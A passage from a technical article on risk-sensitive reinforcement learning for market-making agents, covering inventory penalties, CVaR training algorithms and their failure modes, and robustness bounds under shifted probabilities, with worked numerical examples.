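| γ | Average spread | Mean profit, skewed quotes | Mean profit, centred quotes | Standard deviation, skewed | Standard deviation, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.35 | 68.6 | 68.8 | 8.7 | 12.8 |
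| 0.1 | 1.49 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 6.6 | 12.7 |
| 1 | 3.02 | 31.4 | 44.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 |

At γ = 0.1, skewing the quotes cut the standard deviation of profit by 48% and mean profit by 5%. At γ = 0.01, it cut the standard deviation by a third and barely changed mean profit, though Avellaneda and Stoikov call the two profit distributions very similar. Raising γ from 0.1 to 1 more than halved the profit for a much smaller reduction in risk. In all these runs, the dealer knew the true σ, A and k, which stayed constant.

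### From variance to a charge on inventory

Skalse and Abate proved that exponential utility has no general per-step reward, so a learning agent needs a substitute. Cartea and Jaimungal used a simpler objective, expected final wealth minus a running penalty on squared inventory. The penalty follows from the variance of inventory profit.

Over a short step Δt, a dealer holding q shares makes an inventory profit of q times the price change. The price change has variance σ²Δt, so the inventory profit has variance q²σ²Δt. A mean-variance reward with risk coefficient λ subtracts λ times this amount:

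reward = profit − λσ²q²Δt = profit − φq²Δt, with φ = λσ².

When the price follows a random walk, the covariances between inventory profits at different steps are zero, because each price change has a mean of zero given everything that has happened so far, whatever the dealer holds. The expected charges over a day therefore add up to exactly λ times the variance of the day's inventory profit. The agent also needs no estimate of its own average profit, unlike an agent trained on reward volatility.

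If each price fall makes another more likely, the covariances are positive for a dealer that keeps its position, and the charge understates the risk. The derivation also assumes that customers know no more than the dealer. Informed customers tend to sell just before the price falls, which makes the dealer's average inventory profit negative. A charge on q² does not include this loss, which Krause treats as a separate cost that the dealer has to recover through a wider spread.

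Feys (2026), in *Avellaneda–Stoikov and Cartea–Jaimungal as One Framework*, connects the running charge to exponential utility. Five conditions on a dealer's preferences, including that its later preferences never contradict its earlier ones, leave exponential utility of final wealth as the only possibility. The running charge is then an approximation for small inventories, and it is valid only if

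φ = γσ²/2.

In the worked example, φ is 0.2. A trading desk that has chosen φ by experience can calculate γ = 2φ/σ² and check whether its quotes imply the same risk aversion. The result applies only to dealers who accept its conditions. Feys acknowledges that these exclude a dealer who cares about the largest loss during the day as well as the final result, and such a dealer may reasonably choose another φ.

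The two approaches give slightly different quotes at this φ, although Feys states that the quotes are identical. The running charge covers the risk of price changes but not the randomness in how many customers arrive, so the dealer adds the risk-neutral margin of 1/k on each side. In the example, the two margins total 1.33 instead of 1.29.

The approximation gets worse when price changes are skewed. Herdegen and colleagues note that a quadratic inventory cost is equivalent to exponential utility when the uncertainty about the price is normal. Suppose the price of each share moves like the lopsided bet, with its frequent gain of 0.1 and rare loss of 10. With γ = 0.1, the quadratic charge for one share is 0.05, close to the cost of 0.07 under exponential utility. For ten shares, the quadratic charge is 5, but the cost under exponential utility is 54. Like variance, the quadratic charge ignores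 skew, and this matters most when the dealer's position is large.

### When volatility changes

The formula φ = λσ² sets the coefficient using the training volatility. Suppose the dealer in the example holds five shares for a tenth of a unit of time. At σ = 2, the variance of its inventory profit is 10 and the charge is 0.2 × 25 × 0.1 = 0.5. If σ doubles to 4, the variance rises to 40 and the matching charge to 2, which requires φ = 0.8. If φ remains 0.2, the charge stays at 0.5, as if the agent's risk aversion had dropped from 0.1 to 0.025. At the higher volatility, the Avellaneda–Stoikov formulas would move the quotes by 1.6 per share held and widen the spread to 2.89. If volatility halves instead, the fixed coefficient is four times too large, and the dealer gives up profit to avoid positions that are now fairly safe.

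In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) trained agents in a 200-step version of the Avellaneda–Stoikov market. The reward at each step is the change in the agent's wealth minus ζ times its squared inventory, and one of their agents used ζ = 0.01. Each step lasts 0.005 units of time, so this corresponds to φ = 0.01/0.005 = 2. At their training volatility of 2, that implies γ = 1, the risk aversion of the most cautious of the three dealers that Avellaneda and Stoikov simulated. The risk aversion implied by a given ζ depends on the step length as well as on volatility, so halving the step while leaving ζ at 0.01 would double it.

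The obvious remedy is to multiply the squared inventory by the current variance of the price. The 2013 paper *High-frequency market-making for multi-dimensional Markov processes* subtracts a multiple of σ²q², summed over the trading session, and calls this a very standard choice. Feys argues that the penalty must include the variance because a constant φ misprices inventory on both turbulent and calm days.

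However, changing the reward is not enough, because developers normally compute it only during training. Once deployed, a fixed policy can respond to volatility only if its state includes volatility and volatility varied during training. Spooner and Savani's agents observe only the time and their inventory, so they would quote the same prices at σ = 4 as at σ = 2, whichever charge they had trained with.

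A smaller position reduces the dealer's loss from price changes that never occurred in training. If the price suddenly falls by 20, a dealer with five shares loses 100 and a dealer with ten loses 200. But the charge only discourages large positions, and the dealer can still build one up if many customers sell in a row. Spooner and Savani also set a hard limit of 50 shares, at which the agent stops quoting on the side that would increase its position. A dealer holding 50 shares would still lose 1,000 in the same fall.

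### Other penalty shapes

When the penalty is proportional to q², each additional share increases it by more than the last. Going from zero shares to one adds 1 to q², while going from nine to ten adds 19. The agent can therefore hold a few shares for a small penalty while it waits for a buyer, but has a strong reason to reduce a large position.

An absolute penalty, proportional to |q|, adds the same amount for every share. If it equals the quadratic penalty at one share, it is only a tenth as large at ten, so it discourages small positions relatively more and large ones relatively less. The difference is greatest when prices have a trend. If the price rises by μ per unit of time and we ignore income from customers, an agent with the quadratic penalty φq² should hold μ/(2φ) shares. With an absolute penalty of c per share, the gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to the position,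 so the agent should hold nothing if μ is below c and as much as it can if μ is above c. A small change in the trend can therefore move its best position from zero to the limit.

Ganesh and colleagues proposed three penalties based on inventory profit instead of position. One uses the standard deviation of that profit over the last ten steps. For a steady position this is |q|σ√Δt, so it works like a penalty on absolute inventory that is proportional to volatility. Another squares the inventory profit at each step. Its average is q²σ²Δt, so it matches the quadratic charge on average and adjusts to volatility during training, but it is noisy and also penalises windfall gains.

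The third counts only losses. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a related reward, which Spooner and colleagues dampened asymmetrically so that the agent earns more from serving customers than from holding stock. On a random walk, the average loss on a position is about 0.4|q|σ√Δt, counting gains as zero. Before the price moves, the agent therefore faces an absolute penalty on its position, with the same leniency towards large positions, even though a loss-only penalty seems to target bad outcomes, as CVaR does. It is more lenient than the standard deviation only when the agent can predict the direction of the price, because a position that follows the trend loses less often.

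The Avellaneda–Stoikov model unrealistically lets the dealer value leftover shares at the mid-price, so the skew disappears as the close approaches. *High-frequency market-making with inventory constraints and directional bets* (2012) adds a terminal penalty of ηq² to force the dealer to sell its inventory before the end of the day. A quadratic penalty makes sense because if selling each share pushes the price down by b, selling q shares at once costs about bq²/2, so η should be b/2.

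*High frequency trading and asymptotics for small risk aversion* (2013) instead treats η as the dealer's subjective dislike of a final order that moves the market. Feys argues that η is a property of the market and that a developer should measure it. Feys's reading is better if the penalty represents a cash cost, and it implies that η should rise when buyers become scarce. The 2013 paper on multi-dimensional processes partly makes this adjustment by multiplying its terminal penalty by the current spread.

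When trading lasts only minutes, the close is always near, so the terminal penalty restrains inventory throughout. Over a whole day, an agent can hold a large position all morning without penalty if it expects to sell by the close.

| Penalty | Cost of five shares relative to one | Change in the penalty if volatility doubles | What it mainly discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed φ times squared position | 25 times | None | Large positions at any time |
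| Squared inventory profit | 25 times on average | Four times as large | Large positions, especially in volatile markets |
| Fixed charge times absolute position | 5 times | None | Any position, including small ones |
| Standard deviation of inventory profit | 5 times for a steady position | Twice as large | Any position, especially in volatile markets |
| Inventory losses only | 5 times on average | Twice as large on average | Positions that the agent expects to lose money |
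| Fixed η times squared position at the close | 25 times if still held, otherwise no cost | None | Holding stock at the close |

Every form of the penalty has a coefficient that someone must choose. Ganesh and colleagues set theirs by trial and error, at 0.4 for the standard deviation, 0.07 for squared profit and 0.3 for losses. When they made a penalty too large, the agent quoted such a wide spread that it stopped trading.

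## Algorithms: training an agent on CVaR

A developer can penalise a dealer for its inventory every minute, but CVaR depends on the cutoff between the worst share of days and the rest, and that cutoff moves whenever training changes the policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula handles this by treating the cutoff as another variable to optimise.

### A threshold and a running total

For a tail share α, the formula is

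CVaR_α(R) = max over y of ( y − (1/α)·E[(y − R)⁺] ).

Here (y − R)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below a threshold y, or zero if it does not. Raising y by one unit adds 1 to the first term and costs 1/α in every episode that ends below y. This is worthwhile as long as fewer than α of the episodes end below y, so the best threshold is the VaR. The insurance strategy from earlier returns +2, −5 or −20 with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. At tail share 0.05 the formula gives:

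| Threshold y | Average shortfall | y − 20 × average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | −20 |
| −10 | 0.2 | −14 |
| −5 | 0.3 | −11 |
| 0 | 0.8 | −16 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −18 |

The highest value, −11, is the strategy's CVaR, and the threshold that produces it, −5, is its VaR.

Choosing a policy is also a maximisation, and the order of two maximisations makes no difference. A developer can therefore fix y, train the agent to minimise its average shortfall below y, and then try other values of y. With y fixed, the agent has an ordinary learning problem in which the reward is zero until the end of the episode, when it receives −(y − R)⁺.

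As with a variance penalty on the total, the agent needs its running total in the state, and Bäuerle and Ott (2011) added it. Suppose the threshold y is 0 and, late in the day, the agent can take a bet that wins 8 or loses 6 with equal probability. With a running total of 2, declining leaves no shortfall and betting leaves an average shortfall of 2, so the agent should decline. With a running total of −10, declining leaves a shortfall of 10 and betting leaves an average of 9, so it should bet. Once it is far enough below the threshold, the agent should accept any bet with a positive average gain, however large the possible loss. Many risk managers would want a trader who is already losing to take less risk.

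The choice of y matters too. The following example adds one option to a counterexample in Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. Each day the agent finds itself in market A or market B, with equal probability. Market B pays 10 for certain. In market A, the agent has three options:

- A large bet loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6.
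- A small bet loses 5 with probability 0.4 and gains 9 with probability 0.6. This is the added option.
- Making no bet returns 0.

At a tail share of 0.5, the CVaR of the whole return is −14 with the large bet, 0 with no bet and 3.4 with the small bet. An agent that makes the small bet always ends below 10 in market A, so its worst half of days are the days in A, where it averages 3.4. With a threshold of y = 9, the average shortfall is 2.8 for the small bet, 4.5 for no bet and 11.8 for the large bet, so the agent learns to make the small bet, which is the best policy. With y = 0, not betting has no shortfall, so the agent learns not to bet. With a poor threshold, the agent therefore learns the wrong policy, and each new threshold requires another round of training.

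An agent trained on CVaR alone may also learn not to trade. Holding nothing has a CVaR of 0, which beats the insurance strategy's −11 even though that strategy is profitable on average. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that some researchers maximise a combination of the mean and CVaR, or use CVaR as a constraint. With the objective E[R] + c·CVaR, the insurance strategy beats holding nothing only if c is below 1/11. Hedging agents need these changes less because they start with a derivative to hedge, so doing nothing leaves them exposed.

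### CVaR at every step

Like variance, the CVaR of the whole return is time-inconsistent. Applying CVaR at each step avoids this, but it is a different and more cautious objective.

In market A, the worst half of the small bet's outcomes combines the full 0.4 probability of −5 with 0.1 probability of +9, which averages −2.2. The large bet scores −20 and no bet scores 0, so the agent declines both bets. The worst half of the days in A is only a quarter of all days, so the same tail share now covers a more extreme set of outcomes.

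The difference grows with the number of steps. Suppose an agent makes ten independent trades, each losing 10 with probability 0.1 and gaining 3 otherwise. At tail share 0.1, the CVaR of the total is about −7. If CVaR is instead applied at each trade, every trade counts as a loss of 10 and the total is −100. The probability of losing all ten trades is one in ten billion. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, call the step-by-step measure very conservative because it allows the worst to happen at every step.

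### Gradients from the worst episodes

Policy gradients are the most popular way to train an agent on the CVaR of its whole return, according to Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. The policy network gives each action a probability, and training makes actions from good episodes more likely and actions from bad episodes less likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015) adapted this to CVaR. Their method runs a batch of N episodes, keeps the αN with the lowest returns, and estimates the gradient as

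(1/αN) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − q) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where the first sum covers only the episodes kept, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action taken at step t, and q is the VaR estimated from the batch.

For example, suppose the worst five of 100 episodes have returns of −30, −20, −12, −10 and −8. With q = −8, their weights are −22, −12, −4, −2 and 0. Training discourages the actions in the −30 episode nearly twice as strongly as those in the −20 episode. The other 95 episodes have no effect, regardless of their returns.

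Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the same update when y is held at q. The algorithm re-estimates the threshold from each batch, so the developer does not have to search for one. Most versions also leave the running total out of the state, which makes the policy easier to learn. But the best policy for CVaR generally depends on what has happened so far, so leaving out the total can rule that policy out.

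The main drawback is that the agent discards most of its experience. With a tail share α of 0.05, it learns from one episode in twenty. Greenberg and colleagues proved that sampling directly from the worst α of episodes would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its usual value. That would make up for the discarded episodes, but it requires knowing in advance which conditions produce bad ones.

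### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning learns from every episode. For each state and action, a network estimates the distribution of the future return, often as a set of quantiles. To learn the 5% quantile, training raises the estimate by 0.05 of a small step whenever a sampled return is above it and lowers it by 0.95 of a step whenever one is below. The increases and decreases balance when 5% of returns fall below the estimate. With 100 evenly spaced quantiles, the average of the lowest five approximates the CVaR at tail share 0.05.

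Several researchers have built agents that choose the action with the highest CVaR in each state. Lim and Malik showed with counterexamples that this rule need not lead to the best policy for either the CVaR of the whole return or CVaR applied at every step. In market A, such an agent scores the small bet at −2.2 and declines it, although the bet would raise the CVaR of the whole return from 0 to 3.4.

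Lim and Malik's alternative tracks the running total and picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall against the remaining target. If there is a single best policy for CVaR, an agent that has already reached it will stay there. But Luo and colleagues point out that nobody knows in general what the method does when it starts from another policy.

### The rise and fall of CVaR value iteration

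Chow and colleagues replaced the running total with a running risk level. The idea comes from Pflug and Pichler, who showed how to divide the worst α of episodes among the states that follow. Let p(s) be the probability of moving to state s, and let ζ(s) be the share of the worst episodes that pass through it. For a fixed policy,

CVaR_α(R) = min over ζ of Σ ζ(s) · CVaR_β(s)(R given s), with β(s) = α·ζ(s)/p(s).

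The minimum covers all divisions in which no β(s) exceeds 1. Suppose α is 0.05, two states are equally likely, and 80% of the worst episodes pass through one of them. The risk level becomes 0.05 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.08 in that state and 0.02 in the other.

Unlike a running total, which can take any value, a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a modest grid can cover its range. Chow and colleagues used value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that follow, and interpolated between grid points. They gave error bounds and claimed that a single run found the best policy for every starting state and every tail share. Several other groups built on the method, and one applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

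Eight years later, Hau and colleagues showed that the claim of optimality was wrong, however fine the grid. The formula above is correct for a fixed policy, but when Chow and colleagues used it to search for a policy, they let the agent choose a different action for each possible division of the worst episodes. In reality, the agent has to commit to a policy first, and that policy determines which episodes are worst.

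The two-market example shows the error. The tail share and the probability of market A are both 0.5, so the risk level in A equals the share of the worst half that falls in A. The table shows the value inside the minimum for three such shares.

| Share of the worst half in market A | Large bet | No bet | Small bet | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 4.0 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 | 4 |
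| 1.0 | 40 | 0 | 3.4 | 40 |
| Lowest value at any share | −14 | 0 | 3.4 | 4 |

The CVaR of each policy is the lowest value in its column. Value iteration instead takes the best action in each row and then the lowest of those values, which is 4, but no policy achieves this. In the original counterexample, without the small bet, the best possible CVaR is 0.

The method can also choose the wrong action. The small bet has the highest CVaR of the three, but it is never the best in its row, so value iteration never selects it. Hau and colleagues give an example in which value iteration estimates a CVaR of 100 but chooses an action whose actual CVaR is 0, although another action would give 50. They also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large.

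Chow and colleagues' method swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum, which can change the answer. The running total avoids this problem because Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula maximises over y. Hau and colleagues also proved that a running risk level does work for VaR, where dividing the episodes is also a maximisation.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision*, traced the failure to inconsistent risk levels. In the two-market example, value iteration assigns market A a risk level of 0.6, where the large bet and no bet tie, but the correct level depends on which of the two the agent chooses. If it makes no bet, all its worst days are in A, so the correct level is 1, at which the same policy calls for the large bet. If it makes the large bet, the correct level is 0.4, at which the policy calls for no bet.

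Godbout and Durand proved that such inconsistencies are the only source of error when evaluating a policy of this kind, and that the error always makes the policy look safer than it is. A developer can check for this error by running the finished policy many times and averaging the worst fraction α of the returns.

They also proved that a single policy based on the state and the running risk level cannot always be best for every initial tail share. In the second example from Hau and colleagues, the best policies for tail shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a risk level of 0.5, but each must take a different action there. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each tail share. This removes one of the method's main advantages, although they still consider the bounded risk level useful.

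### Blindness to success

Policy gradients avoid this error because they measure the returns of whole episodes, but they have a serious fault that Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. An agent that learns only from its worst episodes may never learn from the ones in which it found a good strategy.

They demonstrated this in a maze with a short path and a long path to a target worth 16 points. Each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. The short path has the higher average return, but the long path is better at tail share 0.05, because the guard's average deduction in the worst 5% of episodes on the short path is about 76 points.

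The standard CVaR policy gradient failed to learn the long path. In some batches the agent took it in up to half of the episodes, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent met no guard, never reached the target and scored −32 in all of the worst episodes. The estimated VaR was therefore also −32, so the weight Rᵢ − q was zero for every episode in the update. This made the gradient zero, and the agent stopped learning.

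Suppose that a fraction b of a policy's episodes share the same lowest return, and that b is larger than α. Greenberg and colleagues proved that the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most

n·exp(−2N(b − α)²).

With α = 0.05, b = 0.25 and batches of 400 episodes, the probability of escaping within a million steps is below one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the VaR estimate is more accurate.

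Exact ties are rarer when returns vary continuously, as trading profits usually do. But a dealer that quotes spreads too wide to attract customers earns exactly zero in every episode, so the gradient also vanishes. This can happen even if another policy would have a positive CVaR, or if the developer wanted the agent to accept some tail risk in exchange for profit.

### Keeping the good episodes

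Greenberg and colleagues combined two remedies. The first starts training with a tail share of 1, so the agent learns from all episodes, and lowers the share steadily to the target over the first 80% of training. With this remedy alone, the agent learned the short path, because early training rewarded a high average return.

The second remedy makes difficult conditions more common in training. After each batch, the sampler raises the probability of the conditions found in the worst episodes. It also reweights the episodes to correct for this change. If the guard appears in 50% of training episodes instead of 20%, each episode with a guard counts 0.4 times and each one without counts 1.6 times. This remedy did not cure the blindness on its own, but the agent learned the long path when both remedies were used.

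The combination also worked in two other simulations. In a driving game with a tail share of 0.01, it reduced the average cost in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines. In a task of renting servers to handle user requests, the standard CVaR agent kept eight servers running at all times, while the new agent normally ran five and added more when demand surged.

The sampler needs a simulator, or at least some control over the training conditions. It can make guards or surges more frequent, but only if the developer has included them. Because the samples are reweighted, the agent still optimises CVaR under the original probabilities, so training on more surges does not prepare it for a market in which surges are more common.

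Luo and colleagues do not need that control. Their policy mixes a risk-neutral part, trained on all the episodes collected, with an adjustable part trained on the worst ones. A second network sets the weight of each part in each state. In a similar maze, the agent relied on the adjustable part mainly near the start, where the safe and risky paths separate. The method suits tasks in which caution matters in only a few states, so it is less promising for a dealer that has to limit its risk all day.

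Other researchers have turned the CVaR objective into rewards at every step. Return capping (Mead et al., 2025) caps the running total at the VaR and rewards the agent for each change in the capped total. If the cap is 0 and the running total goes from 0 to −3, then 1, then −2, the rewards are −3, +3 and −2, which add up to the capped final return of −2. The agent now learns from every episode, but the correct cap is the VaR of the best policy, which a developer rarely knows in advance. Kim and Min (2024) instead multiply each reward by the predicted probability that the episode will end in the worst α of returns.

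In January 2026, Luo and Delage, in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), proposed the objective

(1 − ω)·CVaR_α(R) + ω·(average of VaR_β(R) for β between 0 and α).

The two parts are equal by the definition of CVaR, so the weight ω changes how the agent learns but not which policy is best. The CVaR part uses the worst episodes, as before. The VaR part uses every episode, and a running risk level is valid for VaR.

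For each episode, the method draws a starting quantile level between 0 and α and updates it as rewards arrive. Suppose the quantile at the current level is −5 and the agent earns 3, with no discounting. The remaining steps have to return −8 to finish at −5, so the new level is the one whose quantile in the next state is −8. An action becomes more likely if its reward plus the estimated return from the next state tends to exceed the current quantile. The method needs the levels only in training, and the finished policy uses only the state.

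Luo and Delage compared five methods, with ten runs of each. They modified three standard tasks so that each has a region with noisy rewards, which a cautious agent should avoid. They used a tail share of 0.1 for the maze and 0.2 for the other two tasks.

| Method | Maze | Lunar lander | Balancing a pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | Failed to learn | Learned slowly | Learned slowly, but avoided the noise |
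| Predicted tail probability | Improved, then failed | Failed to learn | High returns, but did not reliably avoid the noise |
| Return capping | High returns, but not always the safe path | High returns, but did not reliably avoid the noise | High returns, but did not reliably avoid the noise |
| Mixed policy | Not tested | Slightly better than the standard gradient | Faster than the standard gradient, but slower than the others |
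| Quantile gradient | Quickly learned the safe path | High returns, and almost always avoided the noise | High returns, and avoided the noise |

The quantile gradient was the only method that did well on all three tasks, even though return capping had the correct cap in the maze. However, the small batches put the standard gradient at a particular disadvantage. With 20 episodes and a tail share of 0.1, it keeps only two episodes, and the better of the two can set the threshold, which gives it a weight of zero. Greenberg and colleagues used batches of 400. Luo and Delage did not test Greenberg and colleagues' method, because it requires control over the environment.

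Nobody has proved that the VaR part converges when training starts from an arbitrary policy. Luo and Delage suggest reducing ω to zero during training, so that the final stage uses the standard CVaR gradient, which has convergence guarantees. The noise in their tasks also stays in the same place throughout, as it did in the wire-production simulator, so the results give little evidence of how the method handles a risk that moves.

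## Theorems: what the objectives guarantee when probabilities change

Unlike those tests, theorems can cover changes in the risks themselves, and they hold for every change within a stated limit, simulated or not. For each of the three objectives, a theorem gives a lower bound on the agent's average return after the training probabilities shift. The bounds differ in how they measure the size of the shift.

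### CVaR as a worst-case average

CVaR at tail share α is the lowest expected return that reweighting can produce when no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely. In symbols,

CVaR_α(R) = min over ξ of E[ξR], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1,

where ξ is the factor by which the probability of each outcome changes. This is the dual form of CVaR. To see why it holds, try to push the average as low as possible. The best method is to multiply the worst outcomes by the full 1/α until the probabilities add up to 1, and to give everything else a probability of zero. That leaves the worst α share of outcomes in their original proportions, and their average is the CVaR.

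For the insurance strategy, a tail share of 0.1 lets the probability of each outcome grow up to tenfold. The worst reweighting raises the probability of −20 from 2% to 20% and that of −5 from 8% to 80%, and reduces that of +2 to zero. The mean is then −8, which is the CVaR. Maximising CVaR is therefore a form of distributionally robust training, which means training against the worst distribution in a set around the training distribution. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason CVaR protects an agent against errors in its model.

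The floor of −8 is no longer guaranteed if any outcome becomes more than ten times as likely as in training. For example, if the probability of −20 rises to 30%, fifteen times its training value, and the other 70% is at −5, the mean falls to −9.5.

It also fails if a new outcome appears. As Godbout and Durand point out, ξ multiplies probabilities, so an event that had probability zero still has probability zero. If the strategy now returns −60, a new outcome, with probability 0.2 and +2 otherwise, the mean is −10.4, although none of the old outcomes has become more likely. Even a rare new outcome can make the mean negative. If a loss of 1,000 instead takes one percentage point of probability from the original +2 outcome, the mean falls from 1 to −9.02.

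Even when the condition holds, the floor applies only to the mean. Suppose the probability of −20 rises from 2% to 4% and the probability of +2 falls by 2 percentage points. The mean remains positive at 0.56, but the CVaR at 0.1 falls from −8 to −11. The theorem therefore does not protect a risk manager who approved the strategy because its worst tenth of days averaged −8.

Using the dual form twice shows how far CVaR itself can fall. Suppose no outcome becomes more than η times as likely in deployment. The new CVaR at α is the mean after a further reweighting by factors of at most 1/α. Compared with training, the combined factors are at most η/α, and the lowest mean that such factors can produce is the training CVaR at tail share α/η. Therefore

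new CVaR_α(R) ≥ old CVaR_{α/η}(R).

With α = 0.1 and η = 2, the right-hand side is the old CVaR at 0.05, which is −11. The shift in the previous example reaches this floor exactly. For fivefold growth, the floor is the old CVaR at 0.02, which is −20. Further growth does not lower the floor, because reweighting cannot produce a result worse than the worst one in training.

### A budget for the whole trajectory

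A developer is more likely to have a view on single steps, such as the probability that the price falls in the next minute, than on whole days. Proposition 1 of Chow and colleagues connects the two. It imagines an adversary that changes the environment to hurt a fixed policy. The adversary multiplies the probability of moving from state x_{t−1} to state x_t by a factor δ_t(x_t | x_{t−1}), and the probabilities of leaving each state must still add up to 1. Along any complete path, the factors must satisfy

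δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_T ≤ η.

The proposition states that the lowest expected return the adversary can cause is the CVaR at tail share 1/η.

The proof uses the fact that the probability of a path is the product of its step probabilities. The adversary therefore multiplies the path's probability by the product of the factors, written ξ. ξ lies between 0 and η, and its average under the training probabilities is 1 because the new path probabilities add up to 1. These are the conditions of the dual form with 1/α = η.

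This shows that the adversary cannot push the mean below the CVaR. Showing that it can reach the CVaR also requires splitting any given ξ into step factors, which is always possible only if the factors may depend on the whole path so far. The factors in the proposition depend only on the previous state, so the adversary may be unable to reach the CVaR. Suppose an agent loses 1 in the morning with probability 1/2, loses 1 in the afternoon with probability 1/2, and passes through the same state at midday either way. At tail share 3/4 its CVaR is −1.33. An adversary that remembers the morning can reach this by making an afternoon loss certain after a morning without one, but an adversary that sees only the midday state can push the mean no lower than −1.17. In such cases CVaR is still a valid floor, but it is lower than it needs to be.

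Because the product is limited, the worst case cannot occur at every step. An example is an agent that makes ten independent trades, each losing 10 with probability 0.1 and gaining 3 otherwise.

| What the adversary may do | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 |
| Make one trade a certain loss | 5.3 |
| Spend a tenfold budget over the whole day as harmfully as possible | −7 |
| Spend a tenfold budget on every trade | −100 |

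The adversary reaches −7, the CVaR of the total, by making days with three or more losses ten times as likely, making days with two losses about one and a half times as likely, and reducing the probability of all better days to zero.

The −100 comes from an earlier theorem in Osogami's *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012). If probabilities at each step can grow by up to a factor of 1/α, regardless of increases at earlier steps, the worst-case expected total equals CVaR applied at every step. In the example, the day with ten losses becomes ten billion times as likely. Osogami's version is easy to compute by working backwards from the last step, whereas robust problems without this step-by-step structure are NP-hard in general. Chow and colleagues argued that their problem was a tractable exception, but they relied on value iteration that Hau and colleagues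 later showed can choose the wrong policy. Proposition 1 does not depend on that algorithm.

*ACReL* (2021), a paper on adversarial training with CVaR, adds that a per-step limit is hard to set. In the ten-trade example, a factor of 10 per trade gives −100, while a factor of 1.26 per trade, which compounds to 10 over all ten, gives 13.6.

A budget for the whole trajectory has the opposite weakness, because small changes that persist all day use it up quickly. Suppose the price was equally likely to rise or fall in each of the 390 minutes of a trading day in training, but falls with probability 0.55 in deployment. Each fall is only 1.1 times as likely, but any particular sequence of rises and falls with at least 217 falls is over ten times as likely. About two in five days in deployment have that many falls, so a tail share of 0.1 gives no guarantee against this slight downward trend.

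### Floors from the variance and inventory penalties

A variance penalty also protects against reweighting. Measure the size of the change by τ = E[(ξ − 1)²], known as the chi-squared divergence. The change in the mean is

E[ξR] − E[R] = E[(ξ − 1)(R − E[R])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at least −√τ times the standard deviation of R. So

new mean ≥ E[R] − √τ · SD(R).

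If both losses of the insurance strategy become twice as frequent, τ is 1/9 and the floor is 1 − 3.55/3, or −0.18, while the new mean is 0. Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, proved that for small τ the worst reweighting lowers the mean to this floor, apart from terms that vanish faster than √τ. A standard-deviation penalty is therefore the right one for small reweightings.

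The mean-variance objective uses the variance instead, but for any λ the product √τ · SD(R) is at most λ·Var(R) + τ/(4λ). This gives

new mean ≥ (E[R] − λ·Var(R)) − τ/(4λ).

The term in brackets is the agent's objective, so a higher score raises the floor. The floor is highest when λ = √τ/(2·SD(R)), so developers can derive the coefficient from the amount of change they expect.

For larger changes, treating gains and losses equally is again a problem, because it can set the floor too low. At τ = 1, the insurance strategy and its reflection both have a floor of −2.5. The insurance strategy's mean can fall that far, but the reflected strategy never loses money, so no reweighting can make its mean negative.

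The inventory penalty gets its floor from exponential utility. Osogami showed that an agent with this utility acts as if it faced an adversary that must pay for changing the probabilities. The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln ξ under the new probabilities. For a dealer with final wealth W and risk aversion γ, the underlying identity is

−(1/γ) · ln E[exp(−γW)] = min over new distributions of (new mean of W + KL/γ).

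The left-hand side is the certain amount the dealer would accept in place of W. The new mean is therefore at least that amount minus KL/γ.

In the Avellaneda–Stoikov market, the adversary's natural attack is to add a price trend against the dealer's position. A trend of μ has a KL divergence of μ²/(2σ²) per unit of time, and the adversary's penalty is this divergence divided by γ. If the dealer holds q shares, the adversary's net gain is qμ − μ²/(2γσ²) per unit of time. The gain is largest at μ = γσ²q, where it equals ½γσ²q². This is exactly the running inventory charge φq², with φ = γσ²/2. With γ = 0.1, σ = 2 and five shares, the worst trend is 2 per unit of time. The dealer then loses 10 per unit of time and the adversary's penalty is 5, so the net gain is 5, the same as the inventory charge.

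A quadratic inventory penalty therefore helps protect a dealer against a trend it has never seen, but it gives no comparable protection against a change in volatility. A trend of 2 lasting one unit of time has a KL divergence of 0.5. Doubling the volatility in a market of 200 steps has a divergence of about 161, which makes the floor far too low to be useful. A floor under the mean wouldn't reflect the damage anyway, because without a trend the average inventory profit is zero at any volatility.

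The table compares the three floors for the insurance strategy, with a tail share of 0.1 and a γ of 0.1.

| Deployment probabilities | Actual mean | CVaR floor | Standard-deviation floor | Exponential-utility floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses twice as frequent | 0 | −8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 30% at −20, 70% at −5 | −9.5 | None | −10.0 | −23.5 |
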